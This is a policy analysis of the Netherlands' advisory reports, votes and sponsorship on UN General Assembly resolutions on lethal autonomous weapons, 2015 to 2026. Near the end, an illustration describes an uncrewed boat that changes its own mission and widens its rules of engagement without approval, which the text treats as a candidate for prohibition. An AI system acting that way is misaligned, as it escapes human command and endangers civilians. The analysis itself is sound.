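# The Netherlands' votes and positions on UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons

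## The weapons, the UN forums and the Dutch advice behind the policy

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone activates it, can select a target and use force against it without further human intervention. The United Nations uses the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners use killer robots. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. Austria and its partners have also brought a resolution on them to the UN General Assembly in New York every year since 2023, and the Netherlands voted for the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Dutch policy rests on a government letter of June 2022, in which two ministers responded to a 2021 report by two advisory bodies. That report revised the advice the two bodies had given in 2015.

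### Weapons that pick their own targets

Weapons differ in how much they leave to a person, and three common labels for this appear in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV). A person is "in the loop" when he or she chooses the target and the weapon only carries out the attack, as with many guided missiles. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon picks its own targets while he or she watches and can shut it down, as with the Goalkeeper, a gun that protects Dutch frigates against incoming missiles. People are "out of the loop" with the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks enemy radar installations that match its programming. Its users know the type of target but not which radar it will hit, and they cannot call the attack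 off.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions to spare civilians. Attackers must make these judgements about a particular place at a particular moment. IHL has no rule specifically about autonomy. States disagree about whether a person can make the judgements in advance for a weapon that finds its target later, and whether that calls for new rules.

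### New York and Geneva

The General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. A resolution passes by majority (two thirds for certain important questions), abstentions do not count as votes, and no state has a veto. Resolutions are only recommendations. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General to collect views or convene consultations, but it cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon.

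Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state has a seat. The committee usually votes in October or November, and the full Assembly, called the plenary, votes in December on the drafts the committee has approved. A contested draft therefore tends to have two vote counts, which may differ because a state can change its vote or miss one of the votes.

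States can also co-sponsor a draft, which means putting their name to it. Sponsorship does not change the text's legal force, but it shows support more publicly than a yes vote. A delegation may ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, so that states can reject it or abstain on it and still vote for the whole text. Delegations may also give an explanation of vote before or after the voting, although the rules do not let sponsors explain votes on their own draft. These explanations often include reservations that a yes vote alone would not show.

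The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states negotiated in 1980, decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. The parties can add protocols on particular weapons, each legally binding on the states that accept it. The five protocols so far include one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers. The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. A Dutch ambassador chaired the group from 2024 to 2026.

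### The 2015 advice: control in the wider loop

The Dutch government asked for advice in April 2015. By then, a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, had called for a moratorium, and a coalition of NGOs wanted a ban. AIV/CAVV defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria", after a person has decided to deploy it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped". The condition about stopping makes the category narrow. It includes the Harpy but excludes the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air defence missile, because their operators can intervene.

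The two bodies distinguished a narrow loop, in which something or someone selects and attacks a specific target, from a wider loop that covers the whole targeting process. For the wider loop they used NATO's six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. They accepted a weapon that leaves people out of the narrow loop, provided that people decide in the wider one. The commander then makes the decision to use force earlier, when deploying the weapon without knowing which individual target it will strike. To do so, the commander needs to know the weapon and its surroundings better than when using an ordinary weapon.

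Their name for the standard was "meaningful human control". Some proponents of a ban had coined the phrase, according to CNAS (2015), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. AIV/CAVV took over three minimum components from the same centre's work:

- people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful;
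- the makers have designed and tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and its users have had proper training.

An operator who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not meet this standard. Control also weakens as a weapon operates for longer, over a larger area or against a broader class of targets. In a populated area, a weapon that targets vehicles by heat and shape might hit a school bus. The advisers considered "judgment" and "predictability" as alternative terms and rejected both as too limited. They thought "judgment" implied supervision rather than control.

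The Dutch advisers saw no need for new law. They argued that existing rules already required meaningful human control, and that an interpretative guide, perhaps produced within the CCW, could explain the requirement. They rejected a moratorium or ban on legal and practical grounds. In their view, autonomous weapons did not as such fall into any prohibited category. They also argued that much of the technology was civilian, that verification would be intrusive, and that without an agreed definition it was unclear what a moratorium would cover. Only five states had supported the idea in Geneva that spring: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

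The advisers did object to what they called fully autonomous weapons, which would act on "self-learned or self-made rules" and run the entire targeting process, including setting the military objective. They wrote that nobody should use a weapon beyond meaningful human control, but they thought such weapons were unlikely to appear for decades and could not see why a state would want one.

### Objections in parliament, 2016

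The Dutch peace organisation PAX objected on principle that a machine should not make the decision over life and death, even if such weapons could one day comply with IHL. The government nevertheless endorsed the advice in March 2016, and five parties in the House of Representatives then questioned the ministers in writing. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) contains their exchange.

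Most of the criticism concerned the wider loop. Labour members feared that it stretched the idea of control too far. The green party GroenLinks wanted a ban, and wanted a human at least "on the loop". The liberal party D66 put forward PAX's argument that preprogrammed criteria can quickly go out of date when a battle changes, putting civilians at risk. The Socialist Party asked whether the ministers agreed that human control at the moment of selection and attack was crucial. The ministers disagreed, saying that this phase could in principle be autonomous if people exercised enough control before and after it and the use was lawful. They also did not require that someone be able to intervene after launch.

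The ministers replied to PAX's point that a commander must weigh the risk of changing circumstances beforehand and not use the weapon where it does not suit the situation. They added that very few scenarios would allow lawful use with the technology of the day. This safeguard is weaker than the critics wanted, since it would loosen as the technology improved. The ministers also acknowledged that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought it unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control during the attack.

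The Dutch ministers rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance but thought a moratorium was unachievable. They wanted the future GGE to have a mandate to discuss the weapons, but opposed letting it negotiate restrictions such as a new CCW protocol. Six years later, the government favoured such restrictions.

### The 2021 advice: regulate and invest

The advisers had recommended a review after five years. In June 2020 the government asked for one, citing advances in robotics and AI and new insights from the international talks. The AIV published the request as *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020). Pressure also came from parliament, where the D66 member Salima Belhaj proposed in May 2021 that the Netherlands work for a treaty. On 7 December 2021 the defence minister wrote to the House, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2021), that policy still rested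 largely on the 2015 advice. The ministers received the new advice, AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the next day.

The two bodies kept their definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the terms "in", "on" and "beyond the loop", which had not helped the international talks. They instead used a five-level scale from the work of Noel Sharkey, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. At level one, a human selects the targets and starts any attack. At level two, the system suggests targets and a human chooses. At level three, the system selects targets and a human must approve them. At level four, the system selects and attacks targets while a supervisor watches and can abort. At level five, it does both based on preset goals, with no further human involvement. AIV/CAVV called level five fully autonomous and wanted it banned. They considered levels one to four semi-autonomous,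 and lawful if people kept meaningful control.

In 2015 the advisers described an ordinary, permissible autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages specific targets without human involvement "in the narrow loop". In 2021 they used almost the same sentence, without those four words, to describe a fully autonomous weapon. Under that description, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would cover weapons that already exist. But they also listed the Harpy as semi-autonomous, although it matches level five by their own 2015 description, and elsewhere they tied full autonomy to systems that teach themselves rules. The scope of their ban therefore depends on which passage one follows.

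AIV/CAVV argued that machines cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precaution by themselves, so using an autonomous weapon without human control is already unlawful. They proposed that states write this prohibition into an additional protocol to the CCW or a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions. They still opposed a moratorium, which some 30 countries now supported, because civilian technology would be hard to halt and there was too little international support.

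The advisers found the eleven guiding principles that the GGE had produced by 2019 too broad and wanted more specific rules for semi-autonomous weapons. Such rules could depend on the kind of target, the duration of use, the size of the area, the presence of civilians and the operator's ability to monitor and intervene. The advisers thought far-reaching autonomy might be acceptable against incoming projectiles, but much less readily against people. The ICRC opposed any autonomous use of force against people, whereas the advisers thought it could be lawful against combatants where the risk to civilians was minimal.

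AIV/CAVV urged the Netherlands to invest in semi-autonomous systems and develop them with its allies, for the same reasons they wanted rules: the United States, China and Russia were spending heavily, non-state groups were acquiring drones, and a hypersonic missile leaves a human defender too little time to react. They wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons outright but build up less autonomous ones under rules, so their call for a ban was only a limited turn against autonomy in weapons.

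### The government's response of June 2022

In March 2022 the ministers said their ministries needed more time to coordinate and promised their response to the advice for mid-April (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2022). Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren sent it on 17 June, addressing the ten recommendations one by one (Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2022). Their English letter uses "partially autonomous" where the English version of the advice uses "semi-autonomous".

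| Recommendation | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay more attention to developments | Yes |
| 2. Pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Yes, "in full", with conditions on its definition |
| 3. Do more for international rules on partially autonomous weapons | Yes |
| 4. Call on states to put legal reviews of new weapons into national law | In part |
| 5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for regulation | Yes, but without a fixed definition |
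| 6. Develop systems with allies; control exports and investment | Largely |
| 7. Promote common standards within NATO | Yes |
| 8. Make explainable AI the basis of policy | Yes |
| 9. Make agreements with companies and research institutions | Yes |
| 10. Update the advice again | Yes, at "a future milestone" |

The ministers' clearest refusals concerned the fourth recommendation. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The ministers would keep urging other states to do this and to share results where possible, but they declined to seek mandatory full disclosure, citing state security and commercial confidentiality. They also wanted each state to decide whether to use legislation. They refused to have the Dutch review committee coordinate talks with business and science because they thought this would obscure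 its legal task.

Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted the ban "in full", but with considerable qualifications. They warned that too broad a definition would catch the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, while too narrow a one would have no practical effect. They wanted every state active in developing these weapons to join. They also reserved the right to research fully autonomous systems, so that the armed forces would understand what an adversary might use. In their conclusion, they dropped the degree of autonomy as the test and wrote that states must explicitly prohibit weapons that "cannot be used in accordance with international law". The ban's scope therefore depends on which weapons a treaty would list under that heading, which the ministers left to negotiation.

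The way the Dutch described control also changed. In 2015 the advisers had ranked meaningful human control above judgment. By 2021 they were writing that control in practice also concerned "the role of human judgment", and the ministers adopted that phrase. They wrote that the main purpose of the ban was to preserve human judgment in the deployment of autonomous weapons, with human control as the means of doing so. They kept the term meaningful human control but would not define it, because a missile coming in over open sea and a chaotic fight in a crowded city require different degrees of control. The Kingdom of the Netherlands named the 2022 letter as the basis of its policy and referred to "human judgment and control" in its 2024 paper for the Secretary-General, *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*.

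The Dutch position on new law had clearly changed, and Hoekstra and Ollongren acknowledged this. They sorted states into four groups, from those satisfied with existing law to those seeking a wide ban. They wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group, which wanted to clarify existing law but was not ready to accept a ban or positive obligations. The recommendations they adopted fit the third group, which favours a two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. They mentioned a new CCW protocol as an example of how to do this, but did not insist on a treaty.

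The ministers were firmer about where to negotiate. Some states and civil society organisations, frustrated by the consensus rule, wanted to move to another forum, as had happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The ministers stayed with the CCW because all the relevant states take part in it and because they thought progress was possible there. As evidence, they cited the eleven guiding principles, which their own advisers had found too broad. They considered it "highly doubtful" that a protocol or treaty could be effective without the major military powers. They also conceded that many of those powers had little interest in starting negotiations, and under the consensus rule any one of them can block a protocol. The ministers did not discuss the General Assembly as a forum, and its first resolution on the subject was more than a year away.

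## How the Netherlands voted and when it co-sponsored, 2023 to 2026

The Netherlands voted for all three resolutions from 2023 to 2025, but campaigners' lists of co-sponsors include it only for the first. It dropped off the list in 2024, the year a Dutch ambassador began chairing the GGE. Eleven of its NATO allies also dropped off that year, so the chairmanship may not be the reason.

In 2022, a few months after Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote to parliament, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. The first resolution on the subject built on that statement, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The coalition does not name the 70 states. Dutch participation would fit the policy the ministers had just set out, but it is unconfirmed.

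The votes in the table are in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | Dutch plenary vote | Dutch co-sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Yes | Yes |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Yes | Not listed |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Yes | Not listed |
| 2026 text | 163 for, the rest unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

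The last column follows Stop Killer Robots' lists, which may be incomplete because states can add their names until shortly before the committee votes. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the committee's secretary repeatedly asks whether any delegation not shown on the screen wants to co-sponsor a draft. The committee's report to the UN General Assembly refers readers to A/C.1/80/INF/3/Add.1 for the official sponsors and voting patterns of 2025.

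### 2023: a request for views

UN General Assembly resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), has four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly decides or requests something. In the first, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, in particular through the GGE. It then asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, and to invite those of international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, for a report the following year. In the fourth, it put the subject on the agenda of its next session. The Assembly did not ask any state to limit its weapons or to negotiate.

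The preamble contained little that the Dutch government would object to. The Assembly affirmed that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It accepted that new technologies could in some circumstances help protect civilians, and it welcomed the GGE's work. It also acknowledged the contribution of several conferences, the first of them a summit the Netherlands had hosted with South Korea in February 2023.

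According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), Russia's delegate announced votes against the paragraph on the conferences, a preambular paragraph on human rights, operative paragraphs 3 and 4, and the draft as a whole. Russia considered the draft an attempt to move the subject out of the GGE. Iran, which intended to abstain, objected to mentioning an event that had excluded some states. The Netherlands co-sponsored the draft, including all of these paragraphs, so its separate votes on them would add little information about its position.

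The Netherlands voted the same way as nearly all its allies in the plenary. The UN General Assembly's roll call for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records yes votes from all 27 EU members and every NATO member except Türkiye, which abstained. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no. Other abstainers included China, Iran and Israel.

States also voted yes for very different reasons. The United States told the committee that it supported the draft but thought the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument. It opposed any process parallel to the GGE and preferred draft articles it had submitted in Geneva with six other states to clarify how existing IHL applies. Yes votes also came from Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan, four of the five states that had supported a moratorium or ban in Geneva in 2015. After the committee vote, Egypt's representative said that an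 algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

Yes votes fell from 164 in the committee to 152 in the plenary on 22 December, mostly because fewer states voted. Sixteen of the 193 members cast no vote in the committee, compared with 26 in the plenary. Those 26 included five states on the campaign's list of sponsors: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Fiji and Sierra Leone.

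### 2024: two days of talks in New York

In resolution 79/62, the Assembly called for two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states and civil society, to discuss the Secretary-General's report. Human Rights Watch (2024), a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the consultations as a new forum under UN auspices. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, many governments and NGOs had complained to the Secretary-General that the existing forum, the GGE, had made no notable progress after years of deliberation.

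The sponsors tried to reassure supporters of the Geneva talks. As quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the text required the consultations to be "in full complementarity" with the GGE's mandate and to help fulfil it. The Assembly also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to conclude a treaty on the two-tier approach, but did not itself call for one. Stop Killer Robots blamed a few unnamed "highly-militarised states" for cutting the draft back.

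Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had all voted yes in 2023, abstained in 2024. The Netherlands voted yes again, so for the first time it voted differently from a group of European allies. They probably differed more over the New York consultations than over the weapons themselves, since the five abstainers insisted a year later, in a joint explanation of vote, that any negotiations must take place within the CCW. The Dutch government had also preferred the CCW in its 2022 letter, but its yes vote suggests that it did not consider two days of discussion in New York enough of a threat to the Geneva talks to abstain.

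### 2025: "with a view to future negotiation"

The third resolution, 80/57, shifted the focus back to the CCW talks in Geneva. It contained no mandate for more consultations and only encouraged states to hold further exchanges, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) complained. It again noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, but this time added his remark that work in the CCW was moving in the right direction.

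In operative paragraph 3, the Assembly went further than in the earlier texts by naming negotiation as the next step, although it did not commit the CCW's parties to negotiating. It called on them to work towards completing the GGE's elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation". The parties had given the group its task in November 2023, when they agreed to formulate by consensus a set of elements for an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this mandate did not commit them to negotiating a protocol.

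Russia told the committee that the paragraph prejudged the group's work and was an attempt to rewrite its mandate. It said it would vote against this paragraph, the one placing the subject on the next session's agenda, and three paragraphs of the preamble. The plenary kept paragraph 3 by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions.

That is 26 fewer yes votes than the whole resolution received. Of these, 20 correspond to lower turnout, as 157 states voted on the paragraph and 177 on the resolution, so the gap exaggerates the disagreement. The other six are the net result of seven more abstentions and one fewer vote against.

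The Dutch vote on paragraph 3 is unconfirmed. It would be more informative than the vote on the whole text because the question was narrower and closer to Dutch policy. A yes vote would be consistent with the ministers' 2022 letter, but an abstention would be harder to interpret, since the government might have disliked the wording or wanted to avoid making a Dutch chair appear to take sides.

Before the vote, the United Kingdom read an explanation on behalf of 15 states: itself, eleven other NATO members (Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Sweden and Türkiye), Australia, Japan and South Korea. They supported the call on the GGE to complete its work and wanted any future negotiations to take place within the CCW, without prejudging the nature of the outcome.

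The Netherlands did not join them, although its 2022 letter was just as firm about the forum. Its delegate spoke that morning only to introduce a Dutch resolution on transparency in armaments. The Netherlands was free to join if it was not a sponsor, but the statement praised the progress made under the GGE's chair, whom it named, so the Netherlands would have been complimenting its own ambassador. France, Germany and Italy also did not join. The Dutch absence is therefore weak evidence that the Netherlands disagreed with the group, and no evidence that it wanted to negotiate outside the CCW.

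In 2025, the United States stopped voting for the resolutions on autonomous weapons. In the same committee session, it said it would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). It was explaining its opposition to a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands had written with South Korea, so the remark is only indirect evidence of why it changed its vote on autonomous weapons.

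The Netherlands again voted yes, but the United States, its most powerful ally, no longer did. This matters because, in the 2022 policy, the ministers doubted that a protocol or treaty could be effective without the major military powers. The Netherlands was now supporting a text that mentioned future negotiations, although neither Russia nor the United States voted for it. It did not agree to negotiate without them, because the resolution kept the work in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

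### How much the yes votes commit the Netherlands to

Campaigners who welcomed the large majorities also complained that the texts were weak. Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2023 that the first resolution did not go as far as calling for treaty negotiations. In 2024 and 2025 the group called the failure to start negotiations extremely disappointing and argued that most states wanted a treaty. None of the three resolutions started negotiations or set a date for them.

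Judging by the campaign's own figures, a yes vote required little of a state. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement in the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, the rolling text. Three months later, 164 states voted for resolution 80/57. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the CCW has fewer parties than the Assembly has members and some states may have had other reasons for not signing. Even so, well over a hundred states voted for the resolution without having joined the stronger statement.

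The Dutch votes show that the government accepted the General Assembly as a place to discuss these weapons, which the ministers had not considered in their 2022 letter. With these votes, the Netherlands also supported the view that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia rejected that view, arguing that this law applies only in peacetime. The votes show almost nothing about the Dutch position on the questions that divided the Dutch advisers from their critics, such as whether a weapon may select its own target after launch. The Assembly stressed the role of humans in the use of force but did not say how much control they must have, or when. A state could therefore vote yes whether it accepted control in the wider loop or demanded a human decision before every attack.

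### Why the Netherlands left the list of sponsors

Sponsorship tells us slightly more about a state's position than its vote does, because many states that support a text do not sponsor it. Stop Killer Robots listed 43 sponsors in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, including Austria. The number of NATO members among them fell from 15 to three and then to one. The Netherlands was no longer listed in 2024, and neither were Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia. Belgium, Croatia and Norway remained that year, but only Belgium was still listed in 2025.

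One possible reason is that a chair is expected to be neutral. The Dutch ambassador had to find wording that all the CCW's parties could accept, including Russia, which considered the New York resolutions harmful to the Geneva talks. Co-sponsoring them might have made that job harder. The dates fit this explanation, since the Netherlands sponsored the November 2023 text before it held the chair and was absent from the sponsor lists in 2024 and 2025. But this is an inference, as neither the campaigners' accounts nor the meeting records report a reason given by the Netherlands.

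Neutrality also cannot explain why Germany, Italy and Denmark left the list in the same year, since none of them chaired the group. They may have disliked the plan for consultations in New York, and the Netherlands, which preferred the CCW, may have shared their objection. That explanation works less well for 2025, when the sponsors had dropped the consultations and asked the CCW to finish its work, but neither the Netherlands nor the other eleven states that had left came back. The phrase about future negotiation may have put them off, or each may have had its own reasons. Belgium was on all three lists, so NATO membership at least did not rule out sponsorship.

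The Dutch chairmanship ends in 2026, so a similar resolution in 2027 would partly test the neutrality explanation. That explanation would look stronger if the Netherlands sponsored the resolution and Germany, Italy and Denmark did not.

The UN digital library's entry for General Assembly resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), is misleading about sponsorship. Its note of "additional sponsors" includes Russia and China, but neither voted for the resolution, and Russia had urged other states to vote against it. The note also cites the record of the 51st plenary meeting, although the Assembly adopted the resolution at the 52nd, so the names may belong to a different text.

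### The 2026 resolution

In an August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to declare in the First Committee that they intended to begin negotiations urgently. The committee's 2026 resolution received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, seven more than in 2025. It is unclear from the total whether the Netherlands was among the 163 or had returned as a sponsor. As of 5 December 2026, a plenary vote is unconfirmed.

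After the committee vote, states meeting in Geneva agreed to talks that aim to regulate the weapons by 2028. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 states backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. But Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that there was no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

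## What the Netherlands told the Secretary-General in writing

The Netherlands' votes did not show which weapons it counts as autonomous, which of these it wants states to prohibit, or in what legal form. It answered most of these questions in writing after resolution 78/241 asked for states' views. Its paper is dated 26 April 2024. The UN printed a shorter text from the Netherlands, dated 17 May, with the Secretary-General's report that summer. The government said its policy was based on the ministers' 2022 letter, but it did not simply repeat that letter.

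| Point | 2021 advice and 2022 response | 2024 submission | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | AIV/CAVV: nobody can stop the attack after launch | Needs no further human intervention, even if someone could stop it | Substance |
| What to prohibit | AIV/CAVV: fully autonomous weapons. Ministers: weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Weapons that cannot comply with international law, with three possible categories | Mostly clarification |
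| Standard of control | "Meaningful human control" | "A certain level of human judgment and control" | Mostly wording |
| Form of the prohibition | A new CCW protocol, as an example | A binding instrument, preferably a CCW protocol | Substance |
| Form of the other rules | A new CCW protocol, as an example | Left open | Unclear |
| State liability without fault | AIV/CAVV: consider it. Ministers: explore it | Not mentioned | Substance, by omission |
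| Human rights law | Ministers: applies to deadly force outside armed conflict | Generally applies in armed conflict too | Clarification |

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The government describes an AWS as a weapon that, after activation, can select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. The definition that AIV/CAVV kept in 2021 also required preset target criteria, a human decision to deploy the weapon, and an attack that nobody can stop. The government left out all three conditions. Omitting the last has the largest effect, because the category now includes weapons that fire by themselves while a supervisor watches and can stop the attack.

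This seems inconsistent with what defence minister Ollongren told parliament in October 2022. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), she said the Netherlands had no weapons that met the definition of autonomous systems. She said the Goalkeeper was automatic but always under human control, because the crew decides where to point it and whether it may respond automatically, and can stop it. Under the 2024 wording, a Goalkeeper in automatic mode appears to be an AWS.

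The Dutch government wrote that a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons should mark out the subject "without prejudging" whether a weapon can be used lawfully, so fitting the characterisation does not make a weapon a candidate for a ban. Several other states wanted to exclude certain missile defences from the definition, according to the Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly.

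A weapon also remains an AWS if a person must act after activation but this input is "merely nominal". The Dutch paper does not define "nominal", but in the Secretary-General's report it means input that does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. The button-pressing operator in the 2015 advice would be an example. The advisers used that case to judge control, whereas the government uses the idea to decide which weapons the rules cover. An armed force therefore could not avoid the rules by adding a confirmation button. Classification as an AWS on this basis does not by itself make a weapon unlawful.

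### Weapons that change their own task

The government considers autonomous weapons that can change their task, assignment or goal without human approval to be inherently unpredictable and outside a responsible chain of command. This includes weapons that can change their rules of engagement, the instructions on when and against whom to use force.

The advisers had drawn a similar distinction in 2021. They borrowed a description of partially autonomous weapons from the French defence ministry's ethics committee, which specified, among other things, that such weapons cannot change their own programmed criteria. But they did not apply this distinction consistently in their report. The 2024 submission emphasises whether a weapon can change its task, so the Harpy would not be prohibited on that ground.

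The government named three categories that a prohibition could include:

- weapons designed to apply force against civilians or civilian objects;
- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- weapons designed so that a person cannot reasonably predict and control their effects in the circumstances of use.

The categories on civilians and on indiscriminate weapons largely restate existing IHL. A treaty could do more in the category on prediction and control by settling states' disagreement about how much a commander must be able to foresee. The ICRC proposes a stricter version that would also require users to understand and explain what will trigger the weapon to apply force.

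The two Dutch texts differ on weapons that change their own task. In April the government wrote that the category on prediction and control "could include" them, and in May it wrote that the category "includes" them. But the May text still states that such weapons "could potentially be subject to a future prohibition", so the firmer verb may only result from shortening the text.

### An illustration: a ship's gun and a boat that reassigns itself

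The two weapons below are an illustration and do not come from the Dutch paper.

A frigate has a gun to defend it against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the gun detects, selects and fires at missiles without further action by the crew, so it is an autonomous weapon system. It cannot switch to any task other than defending the ship. It is not designed to hit civilians, and over open sea the crew can predict and control its effects. The gun is therefore subject to regulation rather than prohibition. The crew might restrict it to a certain sector and to objects with the speed and course of a missile, and watch for airliners. In a busy port, the gun would need tighter limits, or the crew might have to leave automatic mode off.

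For example, an uncrewed boat might be assigned to protect a convoy against missiles. Its software calculates that destroying the launchers would work better, changes the boat's mission to that, and widens its rules of engagement to include vehicles on shore. This boat is also an AWS, but it is a candidate for prohibition because it changed its task without approval. It would not be a candidate if the software only proposed the new mission and a well-informed officer made the decision.

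The boat example also shows two weaknesses in the test. If the boat's original orders had been to protect the convoy by any lawful means, attacking the launchers would arguably have been part of the task rather than a change to it. The result would then depend on how broadly the commander worded the order, and only the more general requirement of predictable and controllable effects could rule out the boat. The submission also leaves unclear whether nominal approval of a new mission would count as approval, since its rule on nominal input concerns selecting and attacking targets.

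### "Human judgment and control"

The government did not use the term "meaningful human control" in the submission, though Ollongren had called it the starting point of Dutch policy as recently as the October 2022 debate. She and Hoekstra explained in April 2023 that states had not agreed on what the term meant, and that the government's core aim was to preserve human judgment (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2023).

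The change is mostly one of wording, since the ministers had already refused in 2022 to define meaningful human control. But "a certain level" does not imply a minimum, as "meaningful" did, and the advisers had defined that minimum in 2015 with three components. The Dutch paper lists the weapon, its surroundings and its user as factors the level depends on, but does not show how to tell when the level is too low.

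The government suggested measures for retaining judgment and control:

- limits on the types and number of targets, and on time and area;
- human awareness of the situation in the area where the weapon operates;
- an intuitive interface between people and the weapon;
- extensive testing, evaluation, validation and verification;
- extensive legal reviews;
- training for everyone who works with the weapon.

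Most of these resemble the criteria in the 2021 advice, which Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, had called a good basis for regulation. Two safeguards from that advice are missing. AIV/CAVV wanted operators to be able to monitor a weapon remotely and intervene, especially when it uses potentially lethal force. They also wanted designers to make it switch off if it malfunctions or operates longer or over a larger area than planned. The ICRC similarly says that users should be able to intervene as far as feasible, and that a weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or deactivate itself.

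The government introduced its list with "could include" and wanted states to discuss it further, so it has not rejected these safeguards. But omitting them is consistent with its 2016 position, when the ministers did not require that anyone be able to intervene after launch.

### Responsibility and human rights

The passage on responsibility closely follows the 2022 letter. States can be responsible under international law for unlawful acts committed with the weapons they use. People and companies involved at any point in a weapon's life may face civil claims or criminal prosecution, mainly in national courts, with the International Criminal Court as a backstop.

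This leaves a gap that the advisers had pointed out. When a weapon malfunctions in a way nobody could foresee, the operator and the commander have no criminal intent, and the developer may be too far removed from the attack to blame. AIV/CAVV wrote that it might be impossible to hold any individual liable. They suggested strict liability, under which the state would answer for the damage even if it had done nothing wrong, and noted that this would require a new treaty. The ministers promised in 2022 to explore the options. Two years later the government asked for a treaty but did not mention strict liability or explain the omission.

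The government wrote that the protection of human rights law does not generally cease in armed conflict. The ministers' letter had discussed human rights law mainly for deadly force outside armed conflict, where it sets stricter limits than IHL does in combat. The 2024 wording matches the 2021 advice that both bodies of law apply in wartime, and contradicts Russia's view that human rights law applies only in peacetime. The government did not propose a specific rule for police use. Amnesty International argued in its reply that autonomous weapons could not meet human rights standards in law enforcement, because officers must be able to negotiate, calm a situation and judge whether force is still necessary.

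### A binding ban, with the form of other rules left open

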